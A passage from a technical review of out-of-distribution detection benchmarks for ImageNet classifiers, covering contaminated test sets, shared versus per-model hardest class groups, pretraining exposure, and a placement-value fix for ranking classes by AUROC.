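The estimate assumes that the average place equals the place given by the mean AUROC. The two could differ if the classifiers' scores are more spread out at some levels than at others. The estimate also doesn't apply to a shared set of hard classes, where two classifiers that tie at their own level 10 could score very differently, as A and B do if the hard classes are all objects.

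### The same pool as a shared test

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) later used 10,350 images from this pool as the same test set for every classifier, without severity levels. The paper calls this set COOD and tests eight mostly newer classifiers on it, each paired with 21 confidence functions.

They also built a much harder set, which gives their paper its name. It has 655 images from ImageNet-1k's validation set that, on close inspection, show something outside its 1,000 classes. The table gives each classifier's best result on both sets.

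| Classifier | COOD, AUROC | Fi-ImageNet-1k, AUROC | COOD, FPR95 | Fi-ImageNet-1k, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L | 96.6% | 84.2% | 13.8% | 65.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 96.4% | 83.1% | 15.3% | 67.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 81.4% | 20.9% | 69.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 94.9% | 80.3% | 20.8% | 69.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | 94.3% | 81.0% | 22.2% | 64.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.3% | 77.5% | 21.3% | 68.7% |
| SwinV2-B | 93.6% | 77.9% | 24.3% | 73.3% |
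| ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 74.2% | 56.8% | 80.2% |

All the scores in a column come from the same images. The two AUROC columns rank the classifiers in nearly the same order (rank correlation of about 0.92), although every classifier does far worse on the second set. A harder test therefore doesn't necessarily change the ranking as much as level 10 did.

The FPR95 columns agree less, at about 0.55, mainly because DINOv3-7B moves from sixth place to first. But it leads EVA02-L by only 0.6 points on the harder set, and Rozumnyi and colleagues put the standard error of a result on 655 images at nearly 2 points.

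This is weak evidence about the 525 classifiers. Eight is a small sample, and ResNet-50 is so far behind the others that it comes last on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Each figure also uses whichever of the 21 confidence functions did best on that set, so the function often changes from one column to the next. Even on the harder set, the classifiers score well above chance, unlike at level 10.

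The experiment does suggest that a direct check would take little work. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from COOD and ranked the 21 confidence functions on each sample, using EVA02-L. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.952 with the ranking on all 10,350 images, though samples of this size can't reliably separate the best few functions. Running all 525 classifiers on the whole of COOD would take less than 1% of the work of building their own groups, and would show how closely the ranking at each level agrees with a ranking on shared images.

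## Image audits: unseen classes that contain known objects

Most of the scores discussed so far assume that images from unseen classes don't show objects from known ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by eye for eleven test sets used with ImageNet-1k classifiers. They took 400 random images from each set, looked for objects from the 1,000 known classes, and left unclear images out of the count. In three of the sets, more than half of the images showed a known object.

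The table also gives the FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues later measured for EVA02-L, a large classifier, on each full set and on the sampled images that passed the check. Each figure is for whichever of 21 confidence functions did best.

| Test set | Images with a known object | FPR95, full set | FPR95, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species (animals, plants, fungi) | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
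| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Galil and colleagues' pool | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD (random ImageNet-21k classes) | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet (classes from an older ImageNet) | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

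Cleaning lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. It also changed which confidence function did best on seven of the eleven sets, but some of these changes may be due to chance because the clean samples have only 151 to 383 images. SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD score for ImageNet-1k, and known objects probably account for part of its difficulty.

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the class itself overlaps with a known one. For example, Galil and colleagues' pool includes "orange tree", although "orange" is a known class. In incidental contamination, the class is new, but some of its pictures also show something from a known class. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" class in Textures includes many pictures of zebras.

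Better class filters could remove the categorical cases, but finding the incidental ones requires checking each image. Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that software can do this for difficult images, because the software would need a detector that already solves the problem being tested.

To build NINCO, the researchers inspected every image themselves and dropped any that showed even part of a known object or that they were unsure about. They also interpreted the known classes broadly. For example, the keywords for the orangutan class include the scientific name of the Bornean species, but the researchers excluded Sumatran orangutans too, because the word "orangutan" covers both. As a memory aid, they displayed a vision transformer's five best guesses beside each image. This may slightly favor similar classifiers, because a reviewer is more likely to notice an object if it is among the guesses.

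### How known objects distort a comparison

Suppose that a share c of the test images show known objects. If a detector accepts a share a of those images and a share f of the truly unseen ones, then

measured FPR95 = c·a + (1 − c)·f

A perfect detector accepts no truly unseen objects, so its f is 0. If it accepts known objects at the usual rate of 95%, its measured FPR95 on a set with 38.2% contamination is still about 36%. A worse detector that fails to recognize the known objects scores better on the contaminated images.

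Bitterwolf and colleagues show this with a picture of a flying fox, an unseen class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognized the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, which counted as an error. ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image, which counted as a success.

They also scored detectors on their 400 images from Galil and colleagues' pool, before and after cleaning, which left 212 images. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the 188 removed images that each detector accepted. The removed images probably include some unclear ones. Relative Mahalanobis distance is a variant that also uses the image's distance from the training data as a whole.

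| Detector | FPR95, all 400 | FPR95, 212 clean | Accepted among the 188 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax response | 66.5% | 65.1% | 68% |
| EfficientNet-B7, softmax response | 60.8% | 56.6% | 65% |
| EfficientNet-B7, relative Mahalanobis | 56.2% | 45.3% | 69% |

All three detectors accept about two thirds of the removed images, so including these images shrinks the measured differences between the detectors. On EfficientNet-B7, relative Mahalanobis distance leads softmax response by 4.6 points on the full sample and by 11.3 points on the clean images.

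### Cleaning ImageNet-21k

NINCO takes most of its pictures from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from the ID images in style as well as content. To limit this difference, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set of 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21k. They trace contamination in earlier sets partly to gaps in WordNet like the one around "police dog". For example, WordNet doesn't place "herbivore" above "cattle", so pictures of cattle remain in the test. They found this problem so common among living things that they removed every class below "organism".

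Other unseen classes are separate from the known classes in the hierarchy but look the same in pictures. In Galil and colleagues' pool, many images in the class "basin" could equally well belong to the known class "lakeside". Violas look like violins unless a picture shows both, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver wearing one.

Yang and colleagues also point out that a classifier may learn broader categories than its labels suggest. If its only classes are "dog" and "vehicle", it may learn to separate animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat should count as new. For each known class, they used WordNet to find the broadest category that contained no other known class, and excluded everything in that category. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by looking at samples of 50 images, and another 6 hours removing mislabeled images.

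This strictness leaves ImageNet-OOD with no animals or plants, so it can't be used to test whether a detector confuses a viceroy with a monarch or a fur seal with a sea lion. A wildlife survey would need that kind of test.

### Style and new classes

Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD to test whether detectors respond to new classes or to unusual-looking images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The first two columns compare ordinary ID images with unseen classes. In the last column, the ID images are sketches of known classes, and the OOD images are photographs from ImageNet-OOD.

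| Confidence function | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Max-logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

ASH beats softmax response by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it slightly on ImageNet-OOD. None of the eight alternatives that Yang and colleagues tested beat softmax response by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. Max-logit's small gain came from giving higher scores to known images that the classifier had mislabeled. It ranked the unseen images almost exactly as softmax response did.

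Every value in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors usually assign higher confidence to a photograph of something new than to a sketch of something known. Softmax response makes this mistake least often.

Sketches might lie further from the training data than the new classes do, so Yang and colleagues controlled for distance. They split ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes, into 100 groups each by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1k image, using features from a separate network trained without labels. At the same distance, ViM, ReAct and energy (which combines all the logits into one score) still detected the renditions more readily than the new classes.

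Another check ran detectors on five untrained ResNet-50 networks, which have no known classes. Blurred images still scored as more OOD than ordinary ones and noisy images as less OOD, while detection on ImageNet-OOD was close to chance. Some detectors therefore react to image quality even when the network has no known classes.

### Unseen classes inside the validation set

Rozumnyi and colleagues found their unseen classes among the ID images. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabeled all 50,000 images of the ImageNet-1k validation set. Its annotators could not assign 2,597 of them to any known class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these images in three stages:

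1. Two trained annotators separately judged each image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call it OOD, they had to name what it showed and find no known object anywhere in it.
2. Where the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. Where they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

For each image, the annotators had the original label, a description by the language model GPT-5.4 and the results of a reverse image search. They also compared the image with the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to it, and with known classes that people often confuse with the original label.

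They confirmed 655 images as OOD, covering 522 unseen classes. Another 962 contained an object from a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images labeled in ReImageNet as outside the known classes, 197 contained a known object, so even careful relabeling can miss many known objects.

About 55% of the confirmed images show a close relative of their original label, such as a tayra labeled as a weasel. Others have stranger labels, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky. All the confirmed images had passed a human check when researchers built ImageNet. The set therefore selects for human mistakes, much as ImageNet-O selects for mistakes by ResNet-50. Its images make up only 1.3% of the validation set.

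EVA02-L's best FPR95 on these images is 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The best function also varies by dataset. A version of Mahalanobis distance that first rescales the features to equal length works best on Fi-ImageNet-1k and NINCO. ViM works best on SSB-hard, and NECO, which uses the geometry of the features, works best on ImageNet-OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared fifteen sets, and seven functions were each best on at least one.

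Because these images went through the same collection process as the ID data, they are also a check on Yang and colleagues' conclusion about softmax response. On ResNet-50, softmax response has an AUROC of 71.8%, and the best alternative reaches 74.2%. On EVA02-L, the figures are 74.4% and 84.2%. The small gains that Yang and colleagues found may therefore be typical of ordinary convolutional networks, but they don't hold for every classifier.

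An experiment with vision-language models suggests that this set, though hard, does not contain many wrong labels. The models can mostly tell the images apart when given the right class names. When Rozumnyi and colleagues replaced NegLabel's WordNet words with the names of the 522 unseen classes, the average FPR95 of eight models fell to 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%.

A real detector doesn't have those names, and the best substitute depends on the test set. The average FPR95 was 74.6% with WordNet words and 58.6% with look-alikes that GPT-5.4 suggested for each known class. On iNaturalist plants, WordNet was far better, at 1.2% against 40.4%. GPT-5.4 also wrote some of the descriptions that the annotators consulted, which may give its word list a small advantage on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

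### Contamination in the hardest groups

Ranking classes by confidence should push those full of known objects towards level 10, just as a filter that selects confident errors tends to collect mislabeled images. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have audited the severity levels separately.

The two kinds of contamination should affect the ranking differently, because it uses class averages. Suppose a detector gives an average confidence of 0.8 to images with known objects and 0.4 to the rest. A class with known objects in 10% of its images then gets a severity score of 0.44, and one with known objects in 90% gets 0.76. Categorical contamination is therefore much more likely to push a class into the hardest group.

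Even a small share of known classes in the pool could then make up much of level 10. If 1,000 of the 12,563 classes in the 2022 pool were really known classes, they would make up 8% of the pool. If 500 of those reached level 10, they would make up half of that level.

This affects how to read the near-chance scores there. A detector can't separate known objects from other known objects, so its AUROC on fully contaminated classes should be about 0.5 at best. If these classes make up a share c of the group, and the AUROC on the other classes is A, then

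AUROC(level 10) = 0.5c + (1 − c)·A

A score of 0.55 could mean that the detector is close to useless on its hardest unseen classes. It could also mean that A is 0.60 if c is 0.5, or 0.75 if c is 0.8. These cases can't be told apart from the score alone.

Some evidence from single images supports the inference. In the Species set, 57% of all images showed a known object, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found a known object in more than 85% of the images that a strong detector accepted wrongly according to the official labels. Selecting confident images therefore made contamination more common.

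How much more common contaminated classes are in the hardest group depends on the detector. In the sample from Galil and colleagues' pool, relative Mahalanobis distance on EfficientNet-B7 accepted 69% of the removed images and 45% of the clean ones. Softmax response on ResNet-50 accepted 68% and 65%, so contaminated classes might be only slightly more common in its hardest group. The better detector would then be tested on more mislabeled classes at level 10, and it would also lose points for correctly accepting them. On a shared set, both detectors would at least be tested on the same mislabeled images.

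Classes that are far from the known ones in WordNet can still have images that contain known objects. SSB-easy, which is made up of such distant classes, is more contaminated than SSB-hard. Cleaning the two sets also lowered EVA02-L's FPR95 more on SSB-easy (22.7 points) than on SSB-hard (9.1 points).

### Models that have already seen the unseen classes

Many ImageNet-1k classifiers are pretrained on ImageNet-21k. If the unseen classes also come from ImageNet-21k, such a model has already learned them with their labels, perhaps from the test images themselves. Most of the vision transformers in the 2022 study by Galil and colleagues had this pretraining, which may explain part of the transformers' lead.

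Exposure could help or harm detection. A model that has learned to separate fur seals from sea lions might keep features that distinguish the two. It might also respond strongly to fur seals because it has learned to recognize them, and so give them high confidence.

The 2022 and 2023 versions of Galil and colleagues' study describe the effect of pretraining differently. The main text of the 2022 version says that ImageNet-21k pretraining helped somewhat up to level 6, which surprised the researchers. An appendix adds that pretraining on larger datasets worsened detection at the higher levels, which they had expected because of the exposure. The 2023 version still reports a benefit, larger than distillation's at levels 0 to 3, but no longer mentions a loss at high levels. The evidence is therefore stronger for a benefit at low levels than for either a benefit or a loss at high levels.

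NINCO allows a more direct check, because 55 of its 64 classes overlap with ImageNet-21k and nine don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested seven pairs of similar classifiers, one with ImageNet-21k pretraining and one without. Averaging their results over the seven pairs gives these reductions in FPR95 from pretraining:

| Confidence function | 55 classes in ImageNet-21k | 9 classes outside it |
|---|---|---|
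| Softmax response | 13.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.5 points | 21.2 points |

With softmax response, pretraining helped more on the classes it had covered, as one would expect if exposure gives an advantage. With Mahalanobis distance, it helped more on the classes it hadn't covered. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no clear effect of exposure and warn that the two groups of classes differ in size and difficulty. The results still show that pretraining can help with classes it didn't cover, so exposure can't explain the whole benefit.

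Pretraining on a class doesn't guarantee that a detector will reject it as unknown, either. A vision transformer trained to name all the ImageNet-21k classes labeled 92% of the Galápagos fur seal pictures as fur seals. The NINCO study's best detector was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, yet it accepted 98% of those pictures as known.

Exposure may also interact with contamination. EVA02-L was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which labels orange trees as orange trees, not as oranges. Its scores on Galil and colleagues' pool imply that it accepted only about 19% of the kinds of image that cleaning removes, far fewer than EfficientNet-B7, which had no such pretraining. EVA02-L may have learned the test's labeling, including its mistakes, but this comparison mixes different image samples and confidence functions.

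Models tested on a shared set see the same images, but some may have already trained on those classes. Model-specific groups don't correct this, because an exposed model's groups still consist of classes it has trained on. The comparison is fair if a user only wants to know which finished model handles those classes better. If the aim is to predict how models will handle something new, testers should compare models with the same pretraining or use classes that none of them has seen. Such classes are hard to find for CLIP and similar models, which train on vast collections of captioned web images.

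## Whether scores on different class sets can be compared: the formal argument

Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.70 on the 1,000 classes hardest for A, and detector B has 0.60 on the 1,000 hardest for B. The two tests may have no images in common. Galil and colleagues argue that comparing these scores is fair, and they give a short proof that the detector with the higher score at level 10 also does better on one common set of classes. Zhang and colleagues object that using separate groups of classes makes the comparison "ambiguous".

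### The case for separate tests

Any fixed set of unseen classes reflects a criterion that somebody chose, perhaps arbitrarily. A benchmark's builder might select classes by their distance in WordNet, by CLIP's features or by ResNet-50's mistakes, and each choice will suit some detectors better than others. Galil and colleagues therefore apply the same selection rule to every detector instead of testing them all on the same images, and they rebuild the groups for each confidence function. They don't look for an objective measure of how hard an unseen class is.

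They make the same point with their analogy of the climbing fish and the swimming monkey. Testing each detector on the classes it handles worst makes sense when safety is the concern, because someone who can't predict which unseen classes will turn up may want to know how badly a detector can do. A shared set may contain few of the classes that a given detector handles worst.

The analogy is imperfect because height climbed and distance swum have no common unit, while detectors have AUROC. But equal AUROCs can still mean different things. An AUROC of 0.60 is more impressive on classes that nearly every detector gets wrong than on classes that most detectors handle easily.

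### The case for a shared test

*OpenOOD*, the paper that introduced the first version of the benchmark, attributes unfair comparisons and inconclusive results to the lack of a unified benchmark. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to severity levels. They point out that the first group would contain different images for softmax response than for ASH, whereas OpenOOD's sets are the same for every classifier and confidence function.

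De la Jara and colleagues rely on this logic when they use the same pool of OOD images for different ID datasets. For some datasets, they also run the dataset's own OpenOOD tests, where both the ID and OOD images change, to help separate the effect of the ID data from that of the benchmark.

Invented scores for detectors A and B show what can go wrong when the two are not tested on the same set of classes. Z is the group of classes hardest for A, and K is the group hardest for B.

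| Test classes | AUROC of A | AUROC of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| K | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Comparing each detector on its own group gives A a lead of 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. That lead mixes a difference between detectors with a difference between classes, and there are two ways to separate them:

0.10 = (0.95 − 0.60) − (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.35 − 0.25

0.10 = (0.70 − 0.90) + (0.90 − 0.60) = −0.20 + 0.30

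In each line, the first bracket (the detector part) compares the two detectors on the same classes, and the second (the class part) compares one detector on different classes. The detector part is 0.35 in A's favor on K and 0.20 in B's favor on Z. Nobody could work out either figure from the lead of 0.10 alone. When both detectors are scored on the same set, the class part is zero and the whole difference comes from the detectors.

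Zhang and colleagues also object that the procedure has to go through nearly all of ImageNet-21k, which is an exaggeration. The procedure uses 200 images per class, or about 2.5 million on the counts that Galil and colleagues gave in 2022, while Long and colleagues graded 11.6 million images from the same collection. But 2.5 million is still about 46 times as many images as in OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1k combined.

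Language-model testing has a similar problem. Some tests choose each question based on the model's earlier answers, so different models can get different questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that this makes results harder to compare directly and to reproduce, and recommends keeping a full record of the questions. The class groups that Galil and colleagues published serve as such a record.

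Both sides reject ImageNet-O but disagree about the remedy. Zhang and colleagues criticize another software library, PyTorch-OOD, for including ImageNet-O, and cite Galil and colleagues in support.

### The proof for level 10

Write AUROC(A, Z) for A's score on the classes in Z. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that A does better on its hardest group than B does on its own, so AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K).
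2. Z is the hardest group for A, so A can't score lower on K than on Z. This means that AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z).
3. Putting these together, AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K). A therefore does better than B on K.

With the invented scores, the last line reads 0.95 ≥ 0.70 > 0.60. The proof also shows that A's lead on K must be at least as large as its lead at level 10. Here, A leads by 0.35 on K and by 0.10 at level 10.

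Galil and colleagues state step 2 for every set of classes, but it can fail for sets smaller than Z. In the earlier ten-class example, A averaged 0.63 on its three hardest classes but 0.55 on the viceroy alone. The proof still holds because Z and K are the same size.

The two groups also have to come from the same pool. Suppose one tester removes look-alike animals before ranking A's classes, and another keeps them when ranking B's. K can then contain the viceroy while Z can't, so A might score lower on K than on Z.

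The proof holds for any 1,000 classes K from the pool, not only the 1,000 hardest for B. The conclusion can therefore be wrong if the winner's classes are misranked, but not if only the loser's are.

If the level 10 groups really are the hardest for each of the 525 classifiers, the proof extends some of the level 10 results to shared classes. ViT-L/32-384 came first at level 10, so it would beat each of the other 524 classifiers on that classifier's own hardest classes. The best CLIP model scored below the median at level 10, so at least half of the other models would beat it on its own hardest classes. The proof doesn't show how the CLIP model would do on those models' hardest classes.

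### What a win at level 10 leaves open

A win at level 10 shows that the winner does better on classes selected for being hard for the loser, but it shows nothing about Z, the winner's own hardest group. In the table above, A wins at level 10 but trails B by 0.20 on Z. A's win rules out only that B leads on both groups.

The winner can have the lower average over the two groups. Suppose A scores 0.70 on Z and 0.72 on K, while B scores 0.95 on Z and 0.65 on K. A wins at level 10 by 0.05, because its score on Z is compared with B's score on K, but A's average over the two groups is 0.71 and B's is 0.80.

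This limit affects comparisons between confidence functions. If a new function beats softmax response at level 10, as ODIN did on ViT-L/32-384, the proof shows that it also beats softmax response on the group hardest for softmax response, which is the comparison Galil and colleagues rebuilt the groups to avoid. The proof doesn't show that the new function beats softmax response on the classes hardest for the new function.

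Rebuilding the groups for each function still makes the test stricter. Suppose softmax response scores 0.63 on its hardest group, and a new function scores 0.78 on that group but only 0.58 on its own hardest group. The new function would score higher than softmax response on the softmax groups but lower at level 10, where each function is tested on its own hardest group.

Galil and colleagues say that a "mirror" argument works for level 0, but they don't write it out. Let E be the easiest group for A and F the easiest for B, and suppose that A has the higher score at level 0. No group of that size gives B a higher score than F, so

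AUROC(A, E) > AUROC(B, F) ≥ AUROC(B, E)

A therefore does better than B on E. At level 0, E is A's easiest group, and at level 10 it is B's hardest. This makes the result less useful, because it only shows that A does better on classes selected for being easy for A.

There is no such argument for levels 1 to 9. A middle group is neither the hardest nor the easiest, so a detector may score higher or lower on the other detector's group. An invented example with three classes, each its own level, illustrates this.

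| Unseen class | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Doughnut | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Cactus | 0.90 | 0.60 |

From its hardest class to its easiest, A scores 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and B scores 0.60, 0.78 and 0.88. A scores higher at every level, but B scores higher on two of the three classes. The middle level is the most misleading, because it compares A's score on the doughnut with B's score on the ladder, and A does worse than B on both classes.

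Winning at every level guarantees a higher average, because sorting a detector's class scores doesn't change their total. Here the averages are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B. On ImageNet, the guarantee is only approximate because the eleven levels leave out about one class in eight. ViT-L/32-384 won at every level, so it very probably has the highest AUROC on the whole pool. Because the pool is the same for every detector, this is stronger evidence in its favor than any one of its eleven wins.

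### When mean confidence misjudges difficulty

Step 2 of the proof assumes that A's level 10 group has the lowest AUROC of any group of that size. But the procedure ranks classes by mean confidence, which can give a different order from ranking them by AUROC. The counterexamples here and the repair that follows don't come from Galil and colleagues or their critics.

Suppose a detector gives four ID images the confidences 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and there are two images of each unseen class.

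| Unseen class | Confidences | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandelier | 0.95, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Spaghetti | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 |

One chandelier image scores higher than every ID image and the other scores lower than all of them, so the ID image scores higher in 4 of the 8 pairs. Both spaghetti images score lower than every ID image, so the detector separates spaghetti from ID perfectly. Yet mean confidence ranks spaghetti as the harder class.

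The ranking goes wrong because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a mean also depends on their size. Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, note that the ROC curve stays the same under any strictly increasing change of scale. If we square all the confidences, the mean confidences become 0.46 for chandelier and 0.34 for spaghetti, which reverses the order of difficulty without changing any AUROC.

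A detector can therefore score higher than an equivalent copy of itself. Suppose A uses the original confidences, B uses their squares, and each group contains one class. A and B make the same decisions if B's threshold is the square of A's. But A's hardest group is spaghetti, with an AUROC of 1, and B's is chandelier, with an AUROC of 0.5. According to the proof, A should do better than B on chandelier, but both have an AUROC of 0.5 on it.

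Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens on ImageNet. Every classifier's AUROC fell as the level rose, so ordering large groups by mean confidence seems to roughly match their difficulty. This doesn't show that level 10 is the hardest possible group.

Errors are most likely when differences in confidence don't match differences in how hard images are to detect. If nearly all ID images have a softmax response above 0.9, unseen images at 0.85 and 0.30 are about equally easy to reject, but they affect the mean very differently. Max-logit has no upper limit, so a few very large logits can raise a class's mean without making most of its images hard to detect.

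The proof can tolerate a small error in the ranking. Suppose that A's score on Z is higher than its score on the truly hardest group by at most ε. Then

AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z) − ε

and A still does better than B on K if its lead at level 10 is larger than ε. With an ε of 0.02, a lead of 0.05 would be enough and a lead of 0.01 would not.

### Ranking the classes by AUROC

The repair is to replace each unseen image's confidence with the share of ID images that score lower. For N ID images and an unseen image x,

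u(x) = (number of ID images with confidence below κ(x)) / N

Now average u over the n images of an unseen class. The sum counts every pair in which the unseen image scores higher than the ID image, and there are N·n pairs in all, so

mean of u = Pr[κ(ID image) < κ(OOD image)] = 1 − AUROC

This is exact if there are no ties. To allow for ties, count each tied ID image as half.

Statisticians call such a share a placement value, and Inácio and colleagues describe it as a way to standardize test results against a reference population. *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* (2022) defines placement values as the share of scores above each point instead of below, so their average gives the AUROC directly.

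In the example, the chandeliers get values of 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, and both spaghetti images get 0. Chandelier now ranks as the harder class, as it should. Squaring the confidences has no effect, because it doesn't change which ID images score lower.

The AUROC of a group is the average of its classes' AUROCs, so the 1,000 classes with the highest mean of u form the group with the lowest AUROC. Step 2 therefore holds exactly on the images used for the ranking. The test uses new images, so sampling error remains. Galil and colleagues explicitly leave this error out of their proof.

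The repair takes little extra work once the detector has scored the ID images. A program can sort those confidences once, then look up where each unseen image falls among them. Unlike mean confidence, the repair needs ID images for the ranking, and these should be separate from the ID images used in the test. OpenOOD splits ImageNet-1k's validation set into 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and a similar split would work here.

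The same idea works for FPR95 if each confidence is replaced with 1 when the detector accepts the image and 0 when it flags it. The class average is then the FPR95 for that class. The hardest classes by AUROC may not be the hardest by FPR95, so a tester who reports FPR95 should use it to rank the classes.

With this repair, level 10 measures worst-case performance as defined in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024). The worst case is a model's highest average loss on any part of a population that makes up at least a chosen share α of the whole. This equals the average loss over the worst α of the population, which is known in finance as conditional value at risk. Here the population is the set of unseen classes, and α is 1,000/12,563, or about 8%.

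The result guarantees a minimum AUROC even for mixtures that nobody has tested. If no class supplies more than one in 1,000 of the unseen images, the detector's AUROC can't be lower than its score at level 10. This assumes that the classes come from the pool and that their images resemble the pool's. The guarantee would not apply to a camera on a beach where half of the unseen images show fur seals.

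Li and colleagues recommend choosing α to suit the application. In an example about doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, they choose 5% because patients aged 50 or over from the least represented racial group make up that share of the data. Galil and colleagues instead base their group size on the number of training classes, which is unrelated to how often anyone will meet an unseen class.

Li and colleagues also fix an acceptable loss and find the smallest α that meets it. For a detector, a tester could start with the hardest class and keep adding the next hardest until the group's AUROC reached, say, 0.80. The fewer classes this took, the better the detector would handle its worst cases. The tester could use this number to compare detectors on the same pool of classes.

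### Different tests on one scale

Tests with different questions can still give comparable scores if something links their difficulty. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. They model the probability that a language model with ability θ answers a question correctly as

Pr[correct] = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

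Here b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones and is always positive. If one model correctly answers half of the questions of difficulty 2, and another correctly answers half of those of difficulty −1, their raw scores are equal, but their estimated abilities are 2 and −1.

The comparison works because Hofmann and colleagues estimate the difficulty of every question in advance from the results of 102 other models. They then give each model the questions that are most informative about its ability, usually those it has about an even chance of answering correctly. With ten questions per benchmark, the scores predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for a rival method.

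The questions in an adaptive test like this one are chosen to measure ability precisely, whereas the purpose of level 10 is to find a model's worst results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers both tailored tests and one fixed subset for all models. It predicts that the fixed subset will be less accurate for some models, because more of its questions will reveal little about those models' ability.

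Severity levels have no common scale of this kind, since each detector's percentiles come only from its own ranking. Results from the 525 classifiers could in principle provide such a scale, but the formula assumes that a more able model is more likely to answer each question correctly. This assumption fails in the ladder, doughnut and cactus example, because each detector is better than the other on at least one class.

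Hofmann and colleagues also tried models with several kinds of ability, but these did worse on their benchmarks. A single ability may fit unseen classes less well, because the difficulty of those classes can vary widely from one classifier to another.

### Scoring both detectors on both groups

A more direct solution is to test each detector on both its own hardest group and the other's. The results fill in the earlier two-by-two table, repeated here with the comparison that each part supports.

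| Test classes | AUROC of A | AUROC of B | Better on the same classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest for A (Z) | **0.70** | 0.90 | B |
| Hardest for B (K) | 0.95 | **0.60** | A |

The tester should compare scores within a row if fairness means using the same inputs, and the two scores in bold if it means testing each detector on its own worst inputs. These comparisons measure different things, so A can win on the bold scores and still lose in the first row.

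If fairness means predicting which detector will do better in a given use, the rows need weights. Let w be the share of unseen images that come from classes like those in Z, with the rest from classes like those in K. The detectors tie when

0.70w + 0.95(1 − w) = 0.90w + 0.60(1 − w)

which gives a w of about 0.64. A does better if the share is smaller, and B does better if it is larger.

Each row on its own has the same flaw as ImageNet-O, because it uses the failures of one of the detectors being compared. Together, the rows put A and B at a disadvantage once each. If one detector leads in both rows, its lead doesn't depend on which detector's failures the tester used. If a different detector leads in each row, the tester should report both results instead of naming a winner. A third row, for a random sample of the pool, would add a set that neither detector influenced.

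Phang and colleagues built a much larger table of this kind for language tasks, with 18 models and 18 filters. A full table for the 525 classifiers would have 275,625 entries, but each classifier would need only one run over the pool's test images, about 628,000 by the 2022 counts. A file of every classifier's AUROC on every class would be enough to fill in the whole table. Readers could also use that file to score the classifiers on a shared set of classes they choose, or to weight the classes by how often they expect to meet them.

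## How estimation error affects class groups and rankings

Every entry in a file of AUROCs by class would be an estimate from a limited number of images. If testers rank the unseen classes using few estimation images, they put some classes in the wrong group. Separately, the detectors' scores are uncertain when testers use few test images or few classes.

### Ranking classes from a sample

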